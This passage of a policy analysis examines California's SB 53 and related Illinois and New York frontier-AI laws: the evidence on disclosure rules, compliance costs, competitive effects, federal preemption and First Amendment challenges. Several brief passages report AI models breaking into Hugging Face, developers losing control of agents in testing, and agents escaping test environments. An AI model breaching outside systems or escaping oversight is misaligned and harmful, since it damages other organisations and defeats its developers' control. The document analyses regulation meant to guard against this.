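SB 53's framework duty is an example of what Cary Coglianese and David Lazer called management-based regulation in a 2003 article of that name. They argued that a government can prescribe a technology if companies are much alike, and can set a target if it can easily measure results. Making each company plan may be the best option left where companies differ widely and results are hard to measure, which describes frontier AI well.

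The best evidence on whether mandatory risk-reduction plans work comes from pollution regulation. In the 1990s, 14 states passed laws requiring plants to review their production processes and develop their own goals and procedures for reducing the risk from toxic chemicals. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear used data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to test whether plants under these laws cut their releases more, did more to prevent pollution, or reported fewer toxic chemicals. Bennear concluded that the laws had "a measurable positive effect" on plants' environmental performance.

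Bennear's result is the most encouraging one for the approach California has taken. The states chose whether to require plants to write plans, so their plants may have been under other pressures to improve, and the plants supplied the data themselves. But plants in every state reported to the same federal inventory whether or not they had to write a plan, so Bennear could tell that the plans made a difference. AI developers write plans but report no comparable figure.

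After the salmonella outbreak, California's egg producers adopted strict protocols, including testing, vaccination and a system for controlling hazards during production. Ho and colleagues think this programme probably played a substantial part in reducing the disease. If so, the producers' own safety rules achieved what people had credited to the grade cards. The producers had a strong reason to take the rules seriously because the outbreak threatened their business.

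### Statements that changed little

Britain's Modern Slavery Act 2015 requires companies with a turnover of at least £36 million to publish a yearly statement on what they are doing to keep forced labour out of their business and supply chains. A company can comply by stating that it has done nothing. In 2019, an independent review for the British government estimated that about 40% of the companies covered were not complying at all, and found that some of the others treated the statement as a formality.

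California's AB 2013 is a closer example to SB 53. It took effect on the same day and requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines the first statements. Anthropic's was the most detailed. OpenAI posted a short, general description, and Google covered all its generative AI services, from Search to YouTube, in one brief statement. None gave enough detail to protect copyright or personal data, or to support practical demands for better conduct.

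The statute did not require much more. An early version of the bill required "a description" of the data, but after industry objections legislators changed this to "a high-level summary". Shen and colleagues wrote in the law's first month, so developers may yet publish better statements. But as with SB 53's transparency reports, companies could comply while writing very little.

### Why disclosure often fails

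The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider have called mandated disclosure a "spectacular failure", because most people find the large amount of information neither comprehensible nor useful. Federal home loans in the United States, for example, come with 50 disclosure forms. Shen and colleagues note that these forms overwhelm borrowers and do little to stop predatory lending.

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil examined 18 disclosure policies and found many of them ineffective. They thought disclosure could work if the information changed people's choices and those choices pushed companies towards the policy's goal. Their model case was restaurant grading, for which Ho and colleagues say they relied only on the Los Angeles evidence. The reanalysis of that evidence removes their best example, but the toxic release studies still support their reasoning.

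Ben-Shahar and Schneider's objection is strongest for documents that ordinary consumers are supposed to read. Few people expect consumers to read a long system card, and Shen and colleagues think disclosure laws should help journalists, academics and nonprofits interpret these documents for everyone else. SB 53 already depends on such readers but gives them no funding.

Shen and colleagues describe three fallacies in AI data disclosure. The first is a specification gap, where the required information doesn't serve the disclosure's goal. For example, a general description of training data doesn't let an author look up whether a company trained a model on a particular book. SB 53's summaries of risk assessments have the same weakness.

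The enforcement record of nutrition labels, which policymakers often cite as the model for AI disclosure, is rather discouraging. In 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped using random samples to verify labels, and between 1998 and 2008 it secured only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

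Even accurate disclosures can have little impact. When US law began to require labels for sesame, an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, because companies were less likely to be penalized for over-reporting it than for missing a trace. Customers also need an alternative, and if every good model has trained on copyrighted books, those who object have no good one to switch to.

### The California Report's own history

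In the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, the historical cases of tobacco and oil support a duty to disclose. But the cases in which Bommasani and colleagues think regulation worked well are pesticides, building codes and seat belts, and none of these depended mainly on disclosure. Officials evaluate pesticides through toxicity studies and can fine people who misuse them. California's building code sets a maximum height for a stair. The federal government required seat belts in new cars in 1968, nine years after Volvo introduced the modern design, and belts have since saved more than 8,900 lives a year.

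The internet's structural security flaws also persisted even though information about them was available. Researchers had identified the weaknesses long before 1988, when a graduate student's program spread out of control and compromised 5% to 10% of all connected machines within a day. One journal article from 1976 had catalogued 339 computer crimes. Policymakers responded to individual incidents and left the structural flaws in place until they were very hard to remove.

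In the tobacco case, lawsuits forced the release of much of the evidence and imposed most of the cost. The four largest companies settled with 52 states and territories in 1998, for payments estimated at $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years. Bommasani and colleagues call transparency "necessary but insufficient" for consumers to make informed decisions. They chose the cases to illustrate principles and had no comparison groups, so the cases can't show how much difference any one rule made. The cases do suggest that disclosure is most useful when someone with authority acts on it.

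### Do the AI laws meet the conditions?

Disclosure is most likely to change companies' conduct when the figures are roughly accurate, readers can compare them across companies, someone can act on the differences, and a bad figure harms the company.

The frontier AI laws are weakest at helping people compare companies. Each developer chooses its own thresholds and tests, so nobody can rank two companies' transparency reports the way diners can rank restaurants by hygiene grade. Jin and Leslie found that restaurants improved nearly as much in cities where displaying grade cards was optional, although some owners may have expected display to become compulsory. This suggests that the standard format mattered at least as much as the legal duty. SB 53 requires disclosure but doesn't set a standard format. A standard score, however, would be open to inflation. Los Angeles inspectors apparently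 nudged scores up to 90, the cutoff for an A, even though they had no stake in the restaurants, and AI developers would have more reason to inflate scores because they grade their own models.

Governments are probably a better audience for AI disclosures than customers. A diner who avoids a dirty kitchen protects their own health, but a business that switches to a more careful AI developer gains almost no protection from a catastrophe, which could kill people who have never used any model. Those people are more like the neighbours of a chemical plant, and state governments seem to have been the audience that mattered for chemical plants' disclosures. The European AI Office and New York's new office could play a similar role for AI, but California's officials have no duty to analyse developers' frameworks.

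The FDA and other agencies faced hundreds of thousands of food claims, whereas a small team could read every frontier developer's framework in a few weeks. But AI developers' claims are harder to verify, because a laboratory can measure the vitamin C in a carton of juice, while no equally reliable test shows whether a model would help someone build a weapon, and Illinois's audits won't settle that question.

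Los Angeles diners spent less at restaurants with a B hygiene grade, which penalized those restaurants without any prosecution. A 5% difference in revenue would be $1 billion for an AI developer that takes in $20 billion a year, a thousand times SB 53's maximum fine for one violation. But customers seem unlikely to cut their spending that much over a weak safety framework.

### Why the comparison only goes so far

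Researchers could debate whether restaurant grades worked because people get food poisoning every year. Even so, Los Angeles County had only 309 to 431 food-related admissions a year in the original study's data, and one outbreak misled readers of that study for more than 15 years. There is no comparable yearly count of AI catastrophes on the scale defined in SB 53. If the chance of one were 1% a year and the laws cut it in half, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe would rise from about 90% to about 95%, so a decade without one would be almost no evidence about whether the laws had worked.

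They could count near misses instead, such as the 80-odd times OpenAI told California's Attorney General that it had lost control of its agents in testing. A rise in that number could mean models had become more dangerous or companies had become better at noticing near misses. King County may have had a mild form of this problem, since its restaurant ratings seem to have encouraged the public to report more. Reported toxic releases also jumped after the government changed its reporting rules in 1991.

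The other difficulty is finding a comparison group. Bennear could compare 14 states that had planning laws with 36 that didn't, and Ho and colleagues could use Orange County. Practically every large American developer does business in California and so is subject to its disclosure duties. The smaller developers that are exempt from most of these duties are a poor control group because they have less money and usually less capable models. With perhaps a dozen companies to study, researchers may learn more by tracing individual decisions, such as why a company delayed a release or ran an extra test. They would need internal documents, which the tobacco companies released only after lawsuits.

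## Do transparency duties protect the largest developers from competition?

*Pritzker signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, 'picks winners'* (Reed, 2026) reports critics' complaint that the Illinois law is what the leading AI companies want and that it creates new barriers for start-ups. Supporters of transparency duties reply that disclosure barely protects established firms from competition. They seem right about most of the duties now in force, but their argument weakens as legislators add audits and security rules.

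### No approval to wait for, and few firms covered

Licensing can protect established firms just by delaying newcomers. A start-up that has built a model must keep paying its engineers and cloud provider while officials decide whether it may sell. If it spends $30 million a month, a four-month wait costs it $120 million, and a large rival with other products can wait far more easily. SB 53 imposes no wait, because a developer can publish its transparency report on the day it releases the model. It also gives officials who favour established firms no way to block a newcomer.

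The California legislature also exempted small firms from most of the duties. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed adding a revenue threshold of $100 million "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". By September the threshold was $500 million. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* estimates that the law covers about five to eight companies.

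Most of those companies already did much of what the law requires. Anthropic (2025) wrote that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers followed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

If the leading developers have already paid for safety teams and system cards, the law adds almost nothing to their costs. That supports the critics' case as well as the defenders', because a company that reaches the law's threshold without a safety team has to build one. Before 2026, it could have skipped that expense and undercut more careful rivals. Whether losing that option holds back newcomers depends on how much compliance costs.

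### A fixed cost weighs less on a bigger firm

Writing a framework, summarising test results and running a whistleblower channel cost roughly the same for a company with $500 million in revenue as for one with $20 billion. Suppose the work costs $5 million a year, enough to employ about a dozen specialists at $400,000 each. The table shows what share of revenue that would take, along with the shares for much lower and much higher guesses of the annual cost.

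| Developer's annual revenue | Cost of $1 million | Cost of $5 million | Cost of $25 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $500 million | None | None | None |
| Just over $500 million | 0.2% | 1% | 5% |
| $2 billion | 0.05% | 0.25% | 1.25% |
| $20 billion | 0.005% | 0.025% | 0.125% |

If compliance costs $5 million a year, it takes up 40 times as large a share of revenue at the smallest covered firm as at the one with $20 billion. To keep the same profit margin, the smaller firm would have to charge about 1% more. That is a real disadvantage but hardly a decisive one, and it halves once revenue reaches $1 billion. If compliance cost $25 million a year, the disadvantage would be serious. Developers below the revenue threshold avoid these costs, but they still have the small burden of publishing the short notice for each model and reporting critical safety incidents.

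The $5 million is a guess, and good figures are scarce. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls compliance-cost estimates for AI rules "notoriously unreliable". In its experiment, three chatbots played compliance officers and estimated the hours needed to comply with California's privacy rules and a federal reporting rule. Those rules differ too much from SB 53 for the results to settle the question.

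*SB 53 FAQs*, which covers an earlier version of the bill, puts the cost of a training run at the compute threshold of 10^26 operations in the high tens of millions of dollars. For a company whose run costs $80 million, $5 million in compliance costs would add about 6%. Most companies over the revenue line spend far more than $80 million on development, which supports the argument in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) that compliance would be a small fraction of the overall cost. But computing keeps getting cheaper, so smaller companies will be able to afford runs above the threshold. The revenue line will therefore probably help newcomers more in a few years than it does now.

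Critics cited by Brookings worry that the thresholds create a cliff, leading companies to stay just below 10^26 operations or restructure to keep their revenue under $500 million. A company might plausibly stay under the compute threshold if it could still build a good enough model. Restructuring looks harder, because the revenue test counts affiliates' revenue too. Few companies would turn away customers to avoid a cost of about 1% of revenue. A firm whose sales had stalled at $499 million might, but a growing one would pass the threshold within days. It would also have some notice, since the test uses the previous calendar year's revenue.

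The legal threshold doesn't protect smaller developers from indirect costs. Brookings expects transparency reports and risk assessments to become standard in procurement, fundraising and acquisitions, so a start-up may adopt them long before the law requires it. Some venture capital investors have complained that this would raise costs for the companies they fund, while others see good governance as a sign of a stable business. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, objected to SB 53, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. The law may be only partly responsible for these costs, because customers might well have asked small suppliers for risk assessments without it.

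### What Anthropic and OpenAI stood to gain

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. The company argued that without the law, labs with increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. It also praised the exemptions for start-ups. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the law, because it already published a framework and detailed system cards, and the law would make rivals that disclosed less catch up.

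That is a competitive advantage over companies such as Meta and xAI rather than over start-ups. Anthropic also asked for changes that would have raised its own costs, including more detail about tests and safeguards and a power for regulators to update the rules. Its position seems unlikely to be mainly an attempt to keep newcomers out, although a company that already discloses a lot gives up less by asking for more disclosure.

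In its public summary of a letter sent to Newsom on 11 August 2025, OpenAI (2025) warned that start-ups could end up paying for rules meant for much larger firms: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." This argument that regulation entrenches large firms is true of a rule that covers every developer. But by the time of the letter, the Assembly committee had proposed a revenue threshold that would spare early-stage teams.

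The letter's main request would have helped OpenAI. Christopher Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, asked California in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (2025) to treat a developer as compliant if it signed the European Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the Code and had already committed to working with the federal government's AI testing centre. A newcomer with no such agreement would have had to follow the state's rules directly. It could have signed the Code too, but the Code requires more than SB 53 does.

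OpenAI did not back SB 53 until after Newsom had signed it, which is some evidence against the idea that the law protects the largest developers from competition. A company that expected the law to keep rivals out would have had good reason to welcome it.

### The case against Illinois's audits and fees

Several trade associations opposed the Illinois bill, mainly over its yearly audit. In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act Veto Request*, Bos (2026) asked Governor Pritzker to veto the bill or at least strike out the audit section. Writing for NetChoice, an association that campaigns for free enterprise online, she said the section required companies to hire "non-existent auditors". The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) also said there was a shortage of qualified auditors.

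Bos also claimed that the rules would hurt start-ups and smaller companies disproportionately because "large incumbents can more easily absorb" the burdens. But only large frontier developers need an audit, so a start-up pays nothing for one until it earns more than $500 million a year. Her stronger point is that investors may value a company less if it will one day face uncertain costs. This effect should be slight, since the company would face those costs only if it grew large enough to please most investors greatly.

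*Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that Jeremy Kudon, who runs the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, told an Illinois committee that audits were an "expensive requirement" for firms with few or no lawyers. But companies with more than $500 million in revenue usually have lawyers. Kudon's other two objections deserve more attention.

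He argued that smaller companies that adapt other developers' models can end up inside the definition of a frontier model. California's definition of a frontier *developer* seems to prevent this. The California Assembly analysis of the final bill describes a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to reach the threshold. A start-up that uses a small amount of computing power to adapt an open-weight model does not fit that description. Illinois uses the same thresholds, so such start-ups are probably excluded there too, but a sentence saying so in each statute would remove the doubt.

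Kudon also said that $500 million "is actually not that much money" in a fast-growing industry. He is right that more companies will pass a fixed dollar threshold over time. But a company at the threshold will still pay about 1% of its revenue, no matter how many others are above it.

After the signing, Kudon told Reed that the audit sets Illinois apart and that "everything else is defensible" because it is very close to California's law. So even the start-ups' lobbyist objected to little in the disclosure rules themselves.

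The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) represents much larger companies. Its *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026) reports that its members employ more than 1.6 million people. The association wanted Illinois to first study whether credible auditors exist and what standards they would apply, as Virginia has decided to do. The request didn't mention small firms.

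In California, CCIA, TechNet and the state's Chamber of Commerce complained that SB 53 put its duties on large developers and neglected small ones, which could build risky models too. This was almost the opposite of what Bos and Kudon later argued in Illinois. The associations were right that small developers could build risky models, but applying the full duties to them would entrench large developers far more than anything in the present laws, since a $5 million cost would take 10% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 million. The associations would presumably have preferred lighter duties for everyone.

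The largest companies were on both sides in Illinois. Anthropic and OpenAI testified for the bill. Chamber of Progress, a trade group that lists Google, Apple and Amazon among its partners, opposed it, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. If audits gave large companies valuable protection from competition, the richest ones would probably be the most eager for them. Perhaps they judged that the protection wasn't worth the trouble.

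Neither veto letter included an objection to the fees, which legislators added by amendment in May. Levi and colleagues write that the state's emergency agency may divide the cost of running the act pro rata among the large frontier developers. The effect on competition depends on what the shares are based on. For example, if the work costs $8 million a year and is split equally among eight developers, one with $500 million in revenue and seven with $20 billion each, each pays $1 million. That is 0.2% of the small firm's revenue and 0.005% of a big one's. If the agency divides the cost by revenue, the small firm pays about $28,000. Basing the fee on revenue would almost entirely avoid entrenching the largest developers, and New York, which also charges large developers, could use the same method.

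### OpenAI's August 2026 request

On 21 August 2026, a month after it disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in development. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes OpenAI as the first major lab to seek changes to the law. It wanted two additions:

- a duty to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information;
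- stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development, so that models can't get around a developer's own controls.

Both go beyond disclosure because they tell a developer what to do, and both are expensive. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its new safeguards took "substantial engineering work", needed "meaningful compute" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

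Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could give established companies a regulatory "moat", because smaller developers would need staff, monitoring technology, internal policies and review committees, all of which slow development. His objection is a little more credible because his company specialises in AI control systems and might win customers from the rules. He also thought the protections might be necessary even if they had this effect.

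By September 2026, OpenAI had already paid for much of what it wanted the law to require. Lehane (2026) wrote that month in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI monitored everything its Astra model did, including its chains of thought, and required an alignment test before wider internal use. A company that has paid for such safeguards loses little if the law makes them compulsory, and it gains if competitors have to pay for them as well.

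The request may still have been sincere. The Next Web reports that a Google DeepMind employee said only the leading companies are in a position to ease off, and asked whether xAI would "ever slow down voluntarily". A developer that adds costly safeguards alone falls behind those that don't, so even a company that cared only about safety would want a rule that binds its rivals. The motive matters less than which companies the rule would cover. Kimura's moat would appear if the rule covered small developers. Lehane asked for national requirements limited to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier, and warned against entrenching incumbents. If California drafted its amendment that way, start-ups would be exempt.

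### Does a stronger duty have to entrench more?

The duties differ in how far their cost rises with a company's size and in whether the revenue line protects newcomers from it.

Publication costs developers little and may even help newcomers. Trade associations complained in California that disclosure threatens trade secrets. CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) argues that letting companies omit confidential information would work better than making them justify each redaction. But if publication does reveal useful knowledge, it erodes the leaders' advantage over their followers. The objection that a duty exposes trade secrets and the objection that it entrenches the largest developers therefore can't both be strong against the same duty.

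In practice, disclosure reveals little to competitors, because companies publish summaries and can redact trade secrets. A start-up can still read a dozen published frameworks, copy the best provisions, and learn which tests the leading developers consider worth running. It doesn't have to publish its own framework until it reaches the revenue threshold. Anthropic says that sharing its research and explaining its release decisions "strengthens rather than weakens our work". This is easier to believe about safety tests than about methods that make a model more capable. Anthropic redacted evidence about such methods from METR's review because it could help other developers speed up.

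One part of the publication duty could favour the leading developers. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it builds "industry-consensus best practices" into its framework, and large companies tend to write those practices. Kudon complained to Reed that the major companies are essentially regulating themselves, and OpenAI now wants to develop industry standards with other frontier labs. A newcomer could be judged by practices that suit a company with thousands of employees. The risk is slight for now because a newcomer only has to describe its approach, but it would grow if courts or auditors treated those practices as the required standard.

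Incident reporting is the main duty that newcomers below the revenue threshold still face, because it applies to every frontier developer. A report takes a few hours of a lawyer's time, and few developers will ever have to write one. Detecting incidents costs much more. LawAI's proposal to require reasonable detection procedures would apply to small firms too, unless the legislature limited it or judged what was reasonable by a company's resources.

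Some stronger reporting duties would place almost no burden on newcomers. OpenAI wants developers to promptly notify, in writing, any organisation whose systems their models break into during development. A start-up whose models never do this would have no notices to send. Broadening the definition of a critical safety incident would likewise mostly burden the companies that have incidents.

Much of an audit's cost is fixed, but the revenue threshold exempts newcomers entirely. An Illinois audit would have to cost $25 million a year to equal 5% of revenue at the smallest firm that needs one, which seems unlikely for a check on whether a company followed its own rules. Audits should also take less work when a developer has fewer models and a shorter framework, so a small developer with one model should pay less than Google.

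The shortage of auditors is a better reason to worry that transparency duties protect the largest developers. A company that has just crossed the threshold would compete with them for a handful of qualified firms, and would probably pay a high price or wait. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, predicts that the shortage will ease because the audit duty should encourage more firms to enter the business. If it doesn't, paying auditors from a pooled fund would also help smaller developers, as long as contributions were based on revenue.

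**Security and monitoring rules** cost the most. Part of the cost is about proportional to a developer's size, because monitoring a longer training run takes more computing. The rest is engineering work that every developer has to do, whatever its size. Suppose monitoring takes 3% of a developer's computing budget plus $20 million a year for engineers. A developer that spends $200 million on computing would pay $26 million, or 13% of its budget. One that spends $10 billion would pay $320 million, or 3.2%.

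A cost of that size could deter a start-up, although vendors like Kimura's might lower the fixed part by selling ready-made tools. But some of the burden on OpenAI was delay, which has the opposite effect. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August, according to The Next Web. Such delays most affect the developer training the most dangerous model, normally a leader, and give the others time to catch up.

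A stronger duty therefore doesn't have to entrench the largest developers more, provided the revenue threshold applies to it. Exempting small developers from publication and audit duties reduces safety only slightly, since their documents are useful but rarely urgent. The exemption is much harder to defend for security duties, because model weights stolen from a start-up are as dangerous as the same weights stolen from Google, and an agent can escape from a small company's test environment as easily as from OpenAI's, perhaps more easily. A legislature that writes security rules has to accept either some entrenchment or a gap in protection.

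### Developers that the revenue line misses

Revenue is a poor measure of what a developer can afford. A company could raise $2 billion from investors, spend $500 million on computing, build one of the most capable models in the world and use it only in-house. With no sales, California would not require it to produce a safety framework, risk summaries or reports on internal use. xAI may have been a real example of a well-funded developer below the revenue threshold, since the Institute for Law & AI did not count it as a large developer in January 2026. If it was below the threshold, SB 53 did not require it to publish a safety framework.

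The bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 had a better test for such firms. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) shows that it defined a large developer as one that had spent over $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. The bill also counted a model made by distillation, which means training one model to imitate another, as a frontier model if its maker had spent more than $5 million on the computing. Distillation can transfer many of a frontier model's abilities with far fewer than 10^26 operations, so California's compute threshold may miss the resulting model.

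A spending test would increase entrenchment a little. A start-up with no revenue and $200 million in computing costs would have to spend the illustrative $5 million on compliance, or 2.5% of its computing costs, which it could probably afford. The legislature could count a developer as large if it passed either the revenue or the spending threshold. That would cover well-funded newcomers while still exempting a start-up that adapts someone else's model.

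The July 2025 version of California's SB 53 included a partial remedy for small but dangerous developers. If the Attorney General found that less well-resourced developers might create substantial catastrophic risk, the office would have had to send the legislature a proposal for managing it. The final act dropped this requirement, but the Department of Technology could still propose a spending test in its yearly advice on the act's definitions.

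Transparency duties are harder to enforce against foreign developers of open-weight models. California's definition of a frontier developer doesn't exempt them, but a state can't easily collect a fine from a company with no staff or assets in the United States. American firms can also download the published weights and run the model themselves without becoming frontier developers. In his 2025 letter, Lehane predicted that Chinese companies were unlikely to abide by state laws and would benefit from rules that burdened their American competitors.

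Disclosure duties give Chinese developers a negligible advantage, since they would save the equivalent of about 0.025% of a large American rival's revenue. The advantage would be bigger under security rules that delayed American training runs by weeks. Lehane has also said that open models, many of them Chinese, are only months behind the best closed ones, so they would limit how much any American company could profit from regulatory protection. A start-up or business customer that found the protected firms too expensive could switch to a free Chinese model, whose developer may never have published a safety framework.

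## Can the state laws survive federal and constitutional challenge?

Developers have less reason to spend money on complying with a law if they expect Congress or a court to remove it soon. SB 53 was still in force in early December 2026. But Congress had debated bills that would override it, and a November ruling on climate reports by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, casts some doubt on the duty to publish a safety framework.

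### The president's order against state AI laws

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of 50 state ones. An executive order can't cancel a state law. Only Congress can do that, or an agency acting under powers that Congress gave it. The order therefore told federal agencies to put pressure on the states:

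- The Justice Department had to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and make the states on it ineligible for some federal broadband money.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.

The Commerce list must include any law that may unconstitutionally compel developers to disclose information, so SB 53 is an obvious candidate. The order also told advisers to draft a federal law that would leave some state rules in place, such as those on child safety, but the named exceptions do not include rules on catastrophic risk.

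The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reported in June that the Justice Department had created its task force on time but that Commerce had not published its list, due in March. This also delayed the FCC, whose deadline runs from the list's publication. Two members of Congress had asked Commerce in February to put New York's RAISE Act on the list, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence (2026).

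The task force's first known target was Colorado. xAI sued in April over the state's law against algorithmic discrimination, and the federal government joined the case, apparently its first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026). The Justice Department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintentional disparities by race and sex while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity. Colorado had repealed the law by July, according to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026). The equal protection argument doesn't apply to SB 53, which doesn't regulate discrimination. The department does not appear to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act by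 early December 2026.

An FCC standard would probably be challenged in court as well. Bonta and 23 other attorneys general opposed the idea in a December 2025 letter, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). Congress gave the FCC authority over communications, and that authority probably doesn't extend to how a company tests an AI model. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit let California keep its net neutrality law because the FCC had given up its power to regulate broadband in that way and could not stop a state from doing it.

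### What Congress has considered

CSIS recounts that Congress discussed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 and dropped it. Congress was still stalled in June 2026, while the states passed narrower laws than before, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (Levy, 2026).

More recent proposals would replace state duties with federal ones. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the Great American AI Act, released on 4 June, would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.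 House Democrats rejected it within hours, although one of its two sponsors was a Democrat, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

The bar would probably displace SB 53's framework duty and the summaries on internal use, because both concern development. California could argue that the transparency report survives because developers must publish it only when they deploy a model. If the bar had started in January 2027, Illinois could not have enforced its first two years of audits, though the draft's own twice-yearly checks would have filled much of that gap.

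In September, Senate negotiators were working on a stricter bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. That would constrain developers far more than SB 53 does, so preemption can strengthen the rules as well as weaken them. Neither proposal appears to have become law by early December. The White House accord of September is voluntary, so it does not displace state laws.

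### SB 53's provision for a federal standard

SB 53 already lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate, by regulation, a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's incident reporting rules. The federal document must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and its reporting requirements must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. It does not have to require any report to California.

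A developer that wants to use the substitute declares its intent to the office. It then complies with California's reporting rules as long as it meets the federal standard. Breaking the federal standard also violates SB 53, and the Attorney General can seek a fine if the developer is large. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal standard stops meeting these conditions.

Designation by California could make voluntary federal guidance binding on developers that opt in. Suppose a federal agency published guidance that covered California's four kinds of incident and also asked developers to report any agent that escaped a test environment. If California designated the guidance, it could fine a developer that opted in and then hid an escape, even though the developer had broken no federal law. Few developers would opt in unless they already had to follow the federal rule. California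 might also have to rely on federal officials to learn about incidents, and those officials would have no duty to pass the reports on.

The provision covers only incident reports, so it gives developers much less than OpenAI asked for in its August 2025 letter. But the act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, so a contract with strict secrecy terms might exempt a company from part of it.

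### When can a state make a company speak?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it, and companies can rely on it too. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests that courts apply to disclosure laws.

| Test | When courts use it | What the state must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
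| **Strict scrutiny** | The law compels speech that is not commercial | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | The law rarely survives |
| **Intermediate scrutiny** (*Central Hudson*) | The speech is commercial | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary | The law can survive |
| **Lenient review** (*Zauderer*) | The disclosure is commercial, "purely factual and uncontroversial" | The law is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome | The law usually survives |

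Lenient review of required factual disclosures has become less certain since 2018, when the Supreme Court refused to apply it to notices in crisis pregnancy centres because abortion is a controversial subject. Courts have since struck down warnings about cancer risks from acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the danger. Scientists also disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.

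In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the owner of the social network X challenged a California law that required social media companies to report on how they moderated content. The lower court upheld the law under the lenient test. The Ninth Circuit blocked the part that made companies explain how they handled state-chosen categories of content, including hate speech, racism and misinformation. The judges held that these explanations were not commercial speech because they made companies take positions on fraught political topics, so they applied strict scrutiny. But they suggested that a state could require companies to publish their terms of service and existing moderation policies.

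The same court also blocked a law that required online services to assess and report the risk that their products exposed children to harmful content. The judges applied strict scrutiny even though the state would have kept those reports confidential. NetChoice, which later asked Illinois's governor to veto the audit bill, brought the case.

### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

The first constitutional test of an AI disclosure law concerns AB 2013. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

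According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help the public compare models on the market. He declined to use the lenient test because the Supreme Court has applied it only to misleading advertising. Under the intermediate test, he found it too early to decide whether the law required more than necessary, and he warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits".

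xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which does not appear to have ruled by early December. In its July brief, California described the required disclosures as "classic commercial speech", as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports. The state also has support from an organisation that defends free speech. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) sets out the argument that transparency laws can break technology companies' monopoly on information about their systems.

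A broad win for xAI could also endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which filed a brief supporting California, expects the state to win. xAI also argues that AB 2013 destroys its trade secrets and is unconstitutionally vague. The trade secrets argument would be weak against SB 53, which lets developers redact them. The vagueness argument would be stronger, since SB 53 carries fines but leaves terms such as "loss of control" undefined.

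### The November ruling on climate reports

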